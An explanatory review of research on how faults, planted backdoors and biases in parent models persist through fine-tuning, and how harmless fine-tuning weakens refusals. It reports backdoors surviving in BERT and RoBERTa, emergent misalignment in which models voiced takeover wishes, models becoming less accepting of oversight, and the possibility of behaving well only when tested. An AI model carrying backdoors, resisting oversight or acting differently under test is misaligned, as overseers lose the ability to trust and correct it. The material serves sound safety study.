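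In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) audited 200 records of compact and derived models. The evidence identified the model family in 79% of them but a single parent in only 28%. They used the audit to calibrate their method, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole hub. A family such as Qwen1.5 includes separate base models of several sizes, so a family name can leave the exact parent unknown.

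Model cards sometimes name a model's parent when the metadata is missing. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined 2,055 test cases from a benchmark that asks for a derived model's parent. The benchmark's release leaves out the metadata, so the search covered only the text of the cards. The text named the right parent in 54.3% of cases, almost always as the first model mentioned. These models all had recorded parents, so the share is probably lower among models whose publishers recorded none.

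The tag that links a child to its parent contains the publisher and the model's name but not the version, and the parent's repository can change after the child's developer has downloaded it. To identify the version, the developer also needs the commit hash, a code that marks one exact state of a repository. The hub lets users download a model by its hash, but developers still need to record it.

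### Why a model's limits are hard to write down

The Ariane 5 board wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its operating restrictions. A model can have restrictions of the same simple kind. BERT, for example, accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and a programmer can turn that into a precondition:

```
require number_of_tokens(text) <= 512
```

The guidance unit's limit applied to one number, the horizontal bias, and engineers could calculate when a trajectory would reach it. There is no similar limit for how closely a text must resemble the training data. Texts differ in subject, length, spelling and many other ways at once, and a model's accuracy may decline gradually as any of these changes. Pan and colleagues cite a report in which changing "could" to "cud" altered a BERT model's prediction. A publisher could have tested for this only if it had thought of misspellings.

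Testing every condition also takes many tests. As with the safe records earlier, it takes about 300 tests without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the hospital wants that assurance for every combination of ten kinds of letter, five ranges of length and four languages, it has 200 combinations to test and needs about 60,000 letters, each with a known correct answer. Fine-tuning the model again would change its parameters, so the hospital would have to repeat the tests.

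Ajibode and colleagues contrast models with ordinary software libraries, whose behaviour they call deterministic and well specified. Libraries do not always fit that description, as Spark's trouble with negative file sizes showed, but Spark's developers could correct their check by changing one number. Developers who learn that a model translates short sentences badly still do not know how short is too short, or whether other languages are affected.

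Pan and colleagues suggest contracts for facts about language. For example, Spanish has different words for a male and a female doctor and English often does not, so a contract could include a warning that a translation into Spanish has to add information missing from the original. Such contracts might work for grammar, but they would not show how well a model translates.

Publishers could instead list what they tested, the results and any known faults. The hospital could then compare the tested inputs with its own letters. Nobody made a similar comparison between Ariane 5's trajectory and the guidance unit. The hospital would still have to test the remaining differences itself. Many users surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues wanted hubs to require a standard card. That would help if publishers filled it in, but those short of time might submit more generated text. Software could record some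 facts automatically. For example, the program that downloads a parent could copy the parent's commit hash into the child's metadata.

Better records of parentage would also help when someone finds a fault in a widely used model. Fewer than a third of survey respondents had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. When respondents suspected a fault in a parent, they mostly tested their own models instead of following the links. A list of descendants would show which models to test first, but they would still need testing because fine-tuning may remove a parent's fault or leave it in place.

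## Experiments on defects that pass to fine-tuned models

To find out how often a parent model's fault survives, researchers take a pretrained model with a known weakness, fine-tune it on a new task and check whether the weakness remains. Much of the weakness usually remains, but the amount depends heavily on how they fine-tune the model.

### Why fine-tuning leaves faults in place

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's parameters and repeatedly adjusts each one to reduce the error on the new data. A parameter that the new data hardly use gets hardly any correction. Take a model with only two parameters:

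```
output = a * x + b * y
```

Suppose that *x* measures something common in the hospital's discharge letters, and *y* counts misspelt drug names, which never occur in the letters chosen for training. The parent has *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, while the right values for the hospital are 1.2 and 0. Each training step changes a parameter in proportion to the error times that parameter's input. The input for *b* is always 0 in training, so fine-tuning brings *a* to 1.2 but leaves *b* at 3. The model then makes no errors on the training letters but fails on the first letter with a misspelt drug name. As with the missing counter in Knight's Power Peg, the fault is in a part that nobody has exercised.

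In a real model each parameter serves many purposes, so fine-tuning leaves few exactly the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReMoS*, compared the parameters of an image model before and after fine-tuning and found that most had barely changed. Small changes can still matter, since fine-tuning on a handful of examples can weaken a model's safety training, but they rarely correct a defect that the new examples don't involve.

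Fine-tuning may also keep a faulty feature because it is useful. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, studied "non-robust" features, patterns that help a model classify images but can be disturbed by changes too small for people to notice. They speculate that these features also raise accuracy on the new task, in which case fine-tuning would tend to preserve them.

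### The inheritance rate

The inheritance rate is the share of inputs that fool the parent and also fool the descendant:

inheritance rate = (inputs that fool both) ÷ (inputs that fool the parent)

Suppose a hospital that is fine-tuning a general model collects 200 letters in which a misspelling makes the general model name the wrong drug. The fine-tuned model gets 150 of them (75%) wrong. Some of the letters may be hard for other reasons. If a model of the same design, trained without the general model's parameters, gets 30 of them (15%) wrong, then 15 of the 75 percentage points can be explained without inheritance from the general model.

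The rate also doesn't measure how common the fault is. If the 200 letters came from a pile of 10,000, the fault affects 2% of letters in the parent and 1.5% in the descendant.

The two models often have different tasks. The parent may sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object and the descendant into species of bird, so their answers cannot be compared directly. Researchers therefore use the parent to make slightly altered images, called adversarial examples, and count how many the descendant gets wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues calculate the rate this way. They do not subtract the errors that an unrelated model would make, although they report some results for models trained from scratch.

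### Image models that copy a parent's layers

A neural network consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Developers with little data often freeze the parent model's early layers, keeping their parameters fixed, and train only the rest. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, showed how this passes on weaknesses. If two images produce the same values at the last frozen layer, every later layer produces the same output for both, regardless of its training on the new data. An attacker who has the public parent can therefore look for such images without access to the fine-tuned model.

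Wang and colleagues tried this on four tasks, with changes that they judged too small to notice.

| New task | Layers kept fixed | Altered images classified as the attacker intended | Altered images classified wrongly in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | none of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

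The results suggest that freezing more layers passes on more of the weakness, but the comparison is imperfect because the tasks also differed in subject and size of alteration. A further test supports the link with frozen layers. When the researchers targeted each layer of the traffic-sign model in turn, they had the most success at the tenth, the last layer that came unchanged from the parent.

Training more layers needs more data. With 50 photographs of each person instead of 90, the face model's accuracy was 97.69% when all but the last layer were frozen, but 19.1% when two more layers were left free to train. A small developer with little data may therefore have to freeze all but the last layer, even though that method is more vulnerable.

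Wang and colleagues also made ordinary adversarial examples, which cause the parent model to give a wrong answer. Fewer than 0.3% of them fooled the descendants. The researchers attribute this to each descendant having a new final layer. A fault that depends on a part the developer replaces can disappear with that part. Attacks aimed at the shared layers transfer better. In *Headless Horseman* (2020), an attack made without the descendant's final layer lowered a small image classifier's accuracy by over 40%.

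Training every layer does not remove the problem. Zhang, Sang and colleagues compared models trained from scratch with models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned in every layer on the new task. The table gives accuracy on normal and altered images for four of their seven tasks.

| New task | From scratch, normal | From scratch, altered | Fine-tuned, normal | Fine-tuned, altered |
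|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% | 40.2% | 89.8% | 15.7% |
| Cars | 74.5% | 53.6% | 81.3% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR10 (ten kinds of object) | 95.4% | 57.3% | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 2.9% |

On the pets dataset, the parent model raised normal accuracy by 29 points, so a developer might well accept the inherited weakness. On CIFAR10 and the alphabet dataset, it added almost nothing to normal accuracy and made the fine-tuned model far easier to fool.

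To find out whether the weakness came from the parent, the researchers computed a single pattern that misled the parent on most images. Adding this pattern to images from the new tasks greatly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but had little effect on models trained from scratch. Fine-tuned models lost more accuracy when the new task was less similar to ImageNet, and less when the network was larger. The paper describes fine-tuned models as weaker under every additional test, but its figures show two exceptions in 28 comparisons, one on flowers and one on food.

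### Removing what the new task does not need

Training the parent model to resist altered images makes the fine-tuned model more resistant too, but reduces its accuracy on normal images. Zhang, Sang and colleagues combined this training with a correction during fine-tuning. Accuracy on altered pictures of cars rose from 18.6% to 53.5%, while accuracy on normal ones fell from 81.3% to 64.8%. On pets, normal accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. The parent model's developer has to do the first step, and most downstream developers have no influence over that.

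ReMoS is a tool for the downstream developer. It runs the new data through the parent and counts how often they activate the neurons that each parameter connects. It then ranks every parameter by use and by size, and subtracts the second rank from the first. In an invented network with four parameters:

| Parameter | Size | Use by the new data | Rank by use | Rank by size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
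| A | 0.3 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| C | 0.1 | 60 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.6 | 30 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Parameter B has the lowest score because it matters a great deal to the parent model and little to the new task. ReMoS sets such parameters to zero and then fine-tunes as usual. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested it on seven kinds of fault from earlier research.

| Fault | Inheritance rate after ordinary fine-tuning | Reduction with ReMoS |
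|---|---|---|
| Altered images aimed at the parent's last shared layer | 58% | 75–78% |
| Altered images aimed at its inner neurons | 53% | 63% |
| Fault planted in an image model | 73% | 86% |
| Altered text, two methods | 65% and 95% | 40% |
| Fault planted in a language model through its training data | 97% | 50% |
| Fault planted in a language model through its parameters | 98% | 61% |

Accuracy fell by less than 2% on images and 3% or less on text. Training from scratch gave the lowest inheritance rates on altered images, but its accuracy averaged 58% of what ordinary fine-tuning achieved. Deleting the smallest parameters, a common way to shrink a model, did not reduce the weakness to altered images.

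Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, doubted that counting active neurons identifies the right parameters. Their tool, SeaM, searches for a set that minimises

error on the new task + *α* × (share of parameters kept)

With *α* = 0.5, as in these tests, removing a tenth of the parameters lowers the second term by 0.05. The search therefore removes them if doing so raises the error, on the scale used in training, by less than 0.05. SeaM removed about half the parameters of two image models, while ReMoS removed 10% and 3%. The averages below cover five tasks.

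| Method | Smaller model: accuracy | Smaller model: inheritance rate | Larger model: accuracy | Larger model: inheritance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80% | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| ReMoS | 74% | 40% | 82% | 19% |
| SeaM | 79% | 19% | 84% | 14% |

SeaM lowered the average rate of inherited defects across both models from 73% to 16%. The paper's summary describes this as 57% fewer inherited defects, but the drop is 57 percentage points, or about 78% in relative terms.

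The rerun of ReMoS gave an inheritance rate of 40% on the smaller model, while the original paper had reported 15%. Qi and colleagues traced the gap to dropout, a common training setting that switches off a random part of the network at each step, which the ReMoS team had used and they had not. When they added it, the rate fell from 79% to 44% for ordinary fine-tuning, to 20% for ReMoS and to 12% for SeaM. SeaM still had the lowest rate, but dropout alone had removed almost half of the inherited weakness. The inheritance rate therefore depends on the training method as well as the parent model, and a developer who uses another method should expect a different figure.

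Qi and colleagues tested only image models, and each team evaluated its own tool. Both tools also depend on the new data representing every kind of input the model will receive. If the hospital's sample contains no letters about children, a tool of this kind might remove the parent model's information about children's doses. The researchers measured accuracy on test images from the same collections as the training images, so their figures would not show such a loss. Some researchers go further and try to split models into separately reusable parts, an idea that *NeMo* (2025) traces to Parnas's writing on modules.

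### Planted faults in language models

A backdoor is a fault that somebody deliberately trains into a model. The model behaves normally until a particular signal appears in the input. Backdoors are useful for studying persistence because researchers know exactly which fault to look for afterwards. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes backdoors that survived when others built new models for recognising traffic signs, irises and faces. Only one of the four defences it tested worked, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

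Zhang, Li and colleagues took versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from the late 2010s, that contained planted faults and fine-tuned them to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The fine-tuned models classified 88–94% of normal reviews correctly but gave the wrong answer on 88–100% of reviews that contained the signal that triggered the fault. A developer who tested only normal reviews would have missed the problem. The fault persisted even when the person who planted it had used a different collection of reviews from the developer who fine-tuned the model.

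ReMoS gave inconsistent results, leaving inheritance rates between 18% and 86% across 16 combinations of model, data and method of planting the defect. These models get 6–12% of normal reviews wrong, so even the best result, 18%, leaves some of the defect in place.

BERT has about 110 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots, so the exact rates probably do not carry over to them. The mechanism is more general. The signal never appears in the fine-tuning data, so no training example corrects the model's response to it.

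### Whether social bias comes from the parent or the new data

Two studies from 2022 seem to disagree on whether fine-tuned models inherit social bias that no one planted deliberately. Salman, Jain and colleagues, in *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that biases in pretrained image models could persist after fine-tuning, even if the developer had removed the bias from the new data. Steed, Panda and colleagues, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reduced bias in pretrained language models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks, and found that this did little to make the final classifiers less discriminatory. Their statistical analysis suggested that bias in the fine-tuning data explained the outcome better than bias in the pretrained model.

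The designs ask different things of the parent. Suppose, as a deliberate simplification, that

final bias = 0.2 × parent's bias + 0.8 × bias in the new data

Suppose a fine-tuned model's bias is 20% of its parent's bias plus 80% of the bias in the new data. Studies of such models can then reach different conclusions depending on the data they use. If the parent's bias is 10 and the new data have none, the final bias is 2, all of it from the parent, and a study will report transfer. If both are 10, the final bias is 10. Halving the parent's bias lowers it only to 9, while halving the bias in the data lowers it to 6, so a study of this case will conclude that the data matter more.

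Other differences may contribute. Salman and colleagues included associations they had built into the parent, which can be much stronger and more specific than the stereotypes a language model picks up from the internet. A general measure of stereotypes in a parent may also have little to do with the particular decision a classifier makes.

Steed and colleagues did not entirely rule out the pretrained model as a source of defects. Simple changes to how often certain terms occurred together in the fine-tuning data were ineffective when the model was pretrained. It probably makes sense for the hospital to correct its own data first and then test the finished model for differences between groups of patients, because neither study supports focusing on only one of the two sources.

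### Traits that pass through generated data

Zhang, Sang and colleagues warned that faults might accumulate when one model labels another's training data. Language model developers now often train on text written by another model, and a 2025 discovery makes the warning more concrete.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. The lists did not mention cats, but a "student" model fine-tuned on them alone sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It occurs when the teacher and student share a base model.

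A simple example shows how a trait could pass through numbers only to a student that shares the teacher's base. Suppose a model contains two quantities, a liking for cats and something unrelated, both equal to 1, and the numbers it writes depend on their sum, 2. The prompt raises the teacher's liking for cats to 1.2, so the sum becomes 2.2. A student from the same base starts with both quantities at 1 and has to raise its sum to 2.2 to match the teacher. Ordinary training adjusts both equally, to 1.1 each, so the student now likes cats more than it did. A student from another base might start with quantities of 1 and 1.5. Its sum is 2.5, so training lowers both equally, and its liking for cats falls to 0.85.

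Reading or filtering the data would not catch this, because the lists contain only numbers. The hub's records may not help either, because a developer may not have recorded which model generated the data.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly published model. Schrodi and colleagues reproduced it in 2025 in the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The effect therefore occurs in more than one company's models, but these experiments do not show how often it happens in ordinary development.

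The 2026 paper disputes the explanation and attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular way of training an adapter. LoRA represents the change to each large table of parameters as the product of two narrow tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while the two narrow ones might have 65,536 in total. If the effect depends on this restriction, developers who train all the parameters face less risk. Many others would still be exposed, because LoRA's low cost makes it a common choice. The paper concentrates on openly published models, since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether LoRA was involved in OpenAI's models, where the effect was most reliable.

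### How far laboratory faults resemble natural ones

Most of these experiments use deliberate faults. Researchers find adversarial examples by searching for inputs that make a model fail, and a backdoor responds to a signal that is absent from ordinary data. Natural faults are usually less distinct. For example, a model may perform somewhat worse on one language or one group of people, with no single signal that triggers the fault.

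Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, collect examples closer to ordinary use. In one, GPT-3.5 was 18% less accurate on medical questions in languages other than English. This example shows a fault in a parent model, but not whether the fault would have survived fine-tuning. According to their summary, wrong labels in pretraining data always reduced a downstream model's performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, and also reduced it on familiar kinds once more than 10% of labels were wrong. This is better evidence of inheritance because the harm appeared in the downstream model. The earlier bug reports on T5 contain a similar case, in which a model retrained on English data began its answers in German or Spanish.

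Chen and colleagues' claim that fine-tuned models inherit at least 50% of planted and adversarial weaknesses is too strong, even for laboratory faults. The figure comes from earlier work, including that of Wang and colleagues, whose fully fine-tuned flower model misclassified only 37% of the altered images. Qi and colleagues measured 44% with dropout.

Natural faults could persist more or less often than backdoors, depending on whether the fine-tuning data include examples that correct them. If the general model misreads a common abbreviation, the hospital's letters will contain it many times and fine-tuning will probably correct the error. If it misreads the name of a rare disease, the training letters may contain no example, and the fault should persist much as a backdoor does. The laboratory results are probably a fair guide to how often rare faults persist, but probably overestimate how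 often common ones do.

Researchers could measure this directly by collecting unaltered inputs that a parent model gets wrong and running them through the models fine-tuned from it. Developers would have to agree on what counts as the same task, and they could include only faults that someone had already found. But the inputs would come from ordinary use, so the results would be easier to apply to a model like the hospital's.

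## Experiments on whether safety results survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often leaves a parent model's faults in place, but it can remove its safeguards. Companies that publish language models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests and then test how often they refuse. Experiments since 2023 have found that these refusal results usually don't hold after fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes such a model on discharge letters may therefore be wrong to assume that the published results describe its own version, even if the letters contain nothing harmful.

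A simplified example shows how harmless data could weaken a safeguard. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score from 0 to 10 and refuses anything above 3. A hospital then fine-tunes it on data in which every request gets a helpful answer. Because the data contains no refusals, training favours answering and the threshold rises to 5. The fine-tuned model still refuses a request that scores 9 but answers one that scores 4.

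Real models may work somewhat like this. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking refusals to a small part of the parameter space, which training on other tasks overwrites. It also cites a study that could not separate safety from other abilities as neatly, so the mechanism is still disputed.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on popular collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, with one pass through the data. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table gives the share rated 5.

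| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | 0% | 18.8% |

In every case with category results, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suspected that the original safety training had covered some categories less thoroughly.

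These models are old, but the effect also appears in newer ones. Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs fine-tuned four newer models on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged their refusal rates over seven tests. The average fell in 15 of 16 cases.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
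| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning on code removed most of Llama-3.2's refusals but almost none of Qwen3's, so a developer cannot use the training topic alone to predict how many refusals a model will lose.

In one case study close to the hospital's situation, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A developer who tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

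The direction of these results is more certain than their size. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, a similar collection. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up led to surprisingly large differences in safety scores. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent replies to safety questions, and that automated judges rate these replies unreliably.

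It is also unclear how often fine-tuning weakens safety in published models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines 14 public models from two small families, but developers trained some of them to be unsafe, so the sample cannot show how often developers weaken safety by accident.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes led it to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, including that it wanted to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that, in a control, the same insecure code had little effect when the training data presented it as serving an educational purpose. The broad change therefore seems to depend on both the code and what the examples imply about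 the writer's intentions.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study's headline rate of about 20% came from eight questions chosen after the researchers had seen the answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. For their own replication, they wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10. One was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

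A model counted as misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version, which excludes the general loss of safety that any fine-tuning can cause. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of 12 openly published models showed it in both training runs: DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion). Three more showed it in one run, and seven showed it in neither. The paper's text gives six for this last group, but the table lists seven, which brings the total to 12.

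Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible. The correlation between size and susceptibility was 0.67 across 13 models, but it depends on the few with about 200 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

Small models that resist misalignment from one dataset may still become misaligned when trained on another. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. That advice is closer to the test questions, many of which concern harm to people. Kaplan reports that Qwen 2.5 models largely resisted insecure code in the original study, but that Nghiem and colleagues later misaligned one with bad medical advice.

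*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that even within one model, misalignment varied from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which answers would get worse.

### Checking the measurement before using it

Suppose a study finds that the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the rise might be due to chance. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to detect such a difference reliably. Few studies report how small a change they could have detected.

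Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford, therefore built a test that measures its own error. It covers three traits:

- Self-interest: does the model turn down resources or powers that its task does not need? (30 questions)
- Oversight: does it accept that its operator may stop or modify it? (30 questions)
- Harmful requests: does it refuse them? (35 requests from HarmBench)

Each question on the first two traits came in six wordings. A separate language model classified the replies. The "aligned rate" is Kaplan's term for the share of replies that gave the desired answer.

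The first check measured noise by having every model answer every question twice, with nothing changed between rounds. Across the 40 versions tested, the self-interest score typically differed by about three percentage points between rounds, in no consistent direction. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40, as expected by chance.

Kaplan paired each answer from one model with the other model's answer to the same wording of the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions don't count as differences between the models. The six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so 180 replies carry less information than replies to 180 separate questions would. The margins of error account for this.

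Kaplan then caused shifts of known strength in two models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no reasoning phase. Each training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share with subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. The comparison model was trained only on correct answers. It had the same amount of training on the same questions as the others, so any difference from it must come from the harmful answers.

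With 30 questions, the test could reliably detect a self-interest shift as small as about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on. The smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 8 points in Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points in Llama. Halving these figures requires four times as many questions.

### A shift that reasoning hid

The table shows how many percentage points the aligned rate on self-interest fell below that of the model trained on correct advice. The last three rows instead give the share of new medical questions that the models answered harmfully.

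| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest: Llama | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
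| Harmful medical answers: Llama | not trained | not trained | 26% | 40% | 53% |

The Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers passed with reasoning on. Its shift of −1.2 points was well within the noise, and Kaplan could rule out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction. With reasoning off, the same model shifted by −30.4 points. The real rates of harmful medical advice were probably higher than those in the table, because the classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

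Kaplan also measured activations, the values inside the network as it processes a question, using a method by Nghiem and colleagues. The method finds the pattern of activations that distinguishes replies with a trait, such as power-seeking, from replies without it, then measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along that pattern. At 75% harmful data, the power-seeking reading and the answers given without reasoning had both moved 71% as far as they did at 100%.

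A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In a further experiment on the 75% model, Kaplan limited the number of reasoning tokens:

| Before the answer | Self-interest shift |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | −20.9 |
| Up to 256 tokens of reasoning | −4.7 |
| Up to 1,024 tokens | −1.7 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | −4.4 |

The shift without reasoning is smaller in magnitude than the −30.4 in the main experiment, and a third experiment gave −22.9. These runs used nominally the same setting, so the exact size of the hidden shift is uncertain. All three are far larger than the shift with reasoning on.

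One possible explanation is that the model reasoned its way to a bad conclusion and then gave a respectable answer, but Kaplan found misaligned reasoning before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies. Another is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, the shift shrank from −22.9 to −14.9, while real reasoning reduced it to −4.7. Having a reasoning phase may therefore help a little, though the effect of the dots is barely distinguishable from noise, and the content of the reasoning seems to help more. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would be a better test.

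### Why the reasoning setting belongs in the result

The result with reasoning on was correct for that setting, and users of the 75% model would have received mostly acceptable answers while it stayed on. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. Much like a feature flag, the setting changes what the system does without changing the parameters. A test of one setting does not cover the other, and the part of Google's Service Control that first ran in June 2025 had gone untested in the same way.

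The reasoning setting is therefore part of the operating context and should be reported with any safety result. Kaplan recommends testing both ways and reporting how long the model was allowed to reason. It also matters how unfinished reasoning is handled. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which probably hid some of the shift.

Reasoning does not always protect against misalignment. With reasoning on, the shift still appeared when at least 90% of the data was harmful. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) prompted eight models to use three kinds of effort-saving reasoning, such as looking only for support for a first guess. Each kind markedly raised misalignment in six or seven of the models.

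### Why one overall score can miss a shift

In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven traits in the Qwen model trained on 100% harmful answers. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight by about 16. Even if the other five traits had not changed, an equally weighted average would have fallen by only (18 + 16) ÷ 7, or about 4.9 points. By Kaplan's rule, the run could reliably detect only an overall fall of about 7.6 points or more.

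That run had only about 25 test questions per trait, counting different wordings, and choosing traits with large falls exaggerates the effect. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the main experiments, where self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18.

A general safety test can also miss the risk that matters most in a product. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on questions designed to elicit unfair lending, the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion as justifications rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. This rise is better evidence than the "collapse" in refusals that they also describe on these questions. Refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, which was probably a drop from two to none on a test of 24 questions, since all the percentages for this test are multiples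 of one twenty-fourth.

### Limits of Kaplan's experiment

Kaplan tested only two small open models, on two training topics and in chat conversations. On the second topic, financial advice, training on risky instead of prudent advice moved Llama's self-interest score by 41 points but Qwen's by only 6 with reasoning on, and the effect on Qwen disappears if unclear replies are left out. Most mixtures had one training run, so the point between 75% and 90% at which Qwen's shift becomes visible could differ in another run. Readings also varied by up to 3 points between servers, which is too little to explain the gap of about 29 points between the two reasoning settings.

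The scoring had little human checking. The author labelled 20 replies and an AI assistant labelled 60, and the classifier agreed with these labels on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. The questions also looked like test questions, so the method could give misleading results for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but could not rule it out.

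Training on correct advice did not make either model more self-interested, but it did weaken refusals. This side result matters more to the hospital than the main one, because few developers would knowingly train on medical data that is three-quarters harmful. Compared with the original models, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. With reasoning on, Qwen's rate fell by 9 points, which was within the noise. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they agree with Qi and colleagues' finding that training on ordinary data can weaken refusals.

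### Remedies and the access they need

| Remedy | Access needed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retest the fine-tuned model | Ability to send it questions | Detects self-interest shifts of about 3 to 11 points with 30 questions (Kaplan) |
| Read internal activations | The model's parameters | Showed 71% of the full power-seeking shift where reasoned answers showed none (Kaplan) |
| Mix refusals into the training data | The training data | Worst-rated replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to about 20–22%, against 5.5% before fine-tuning (Qi and colleagues) |
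| Stop training early | Checkpoints saved during training | Avoided misalignment in five of seven cases with at least 90% of the task learned (Schreiber and Goldstein) |
| Lower the learning rate | Control of that setting | Removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance (Schreiber and Goldstein) |
| Constrain each training step | The training data and control of training | Llama-3.1-8B refused 93.6% after legal training instead of 51.9% (Seth and colleagues) |
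| Patch the finished model | Its parameters, the original's and a safety-trained reference | Raised HarmBench refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%, against 87.0% originally (Seth and colleagues) |

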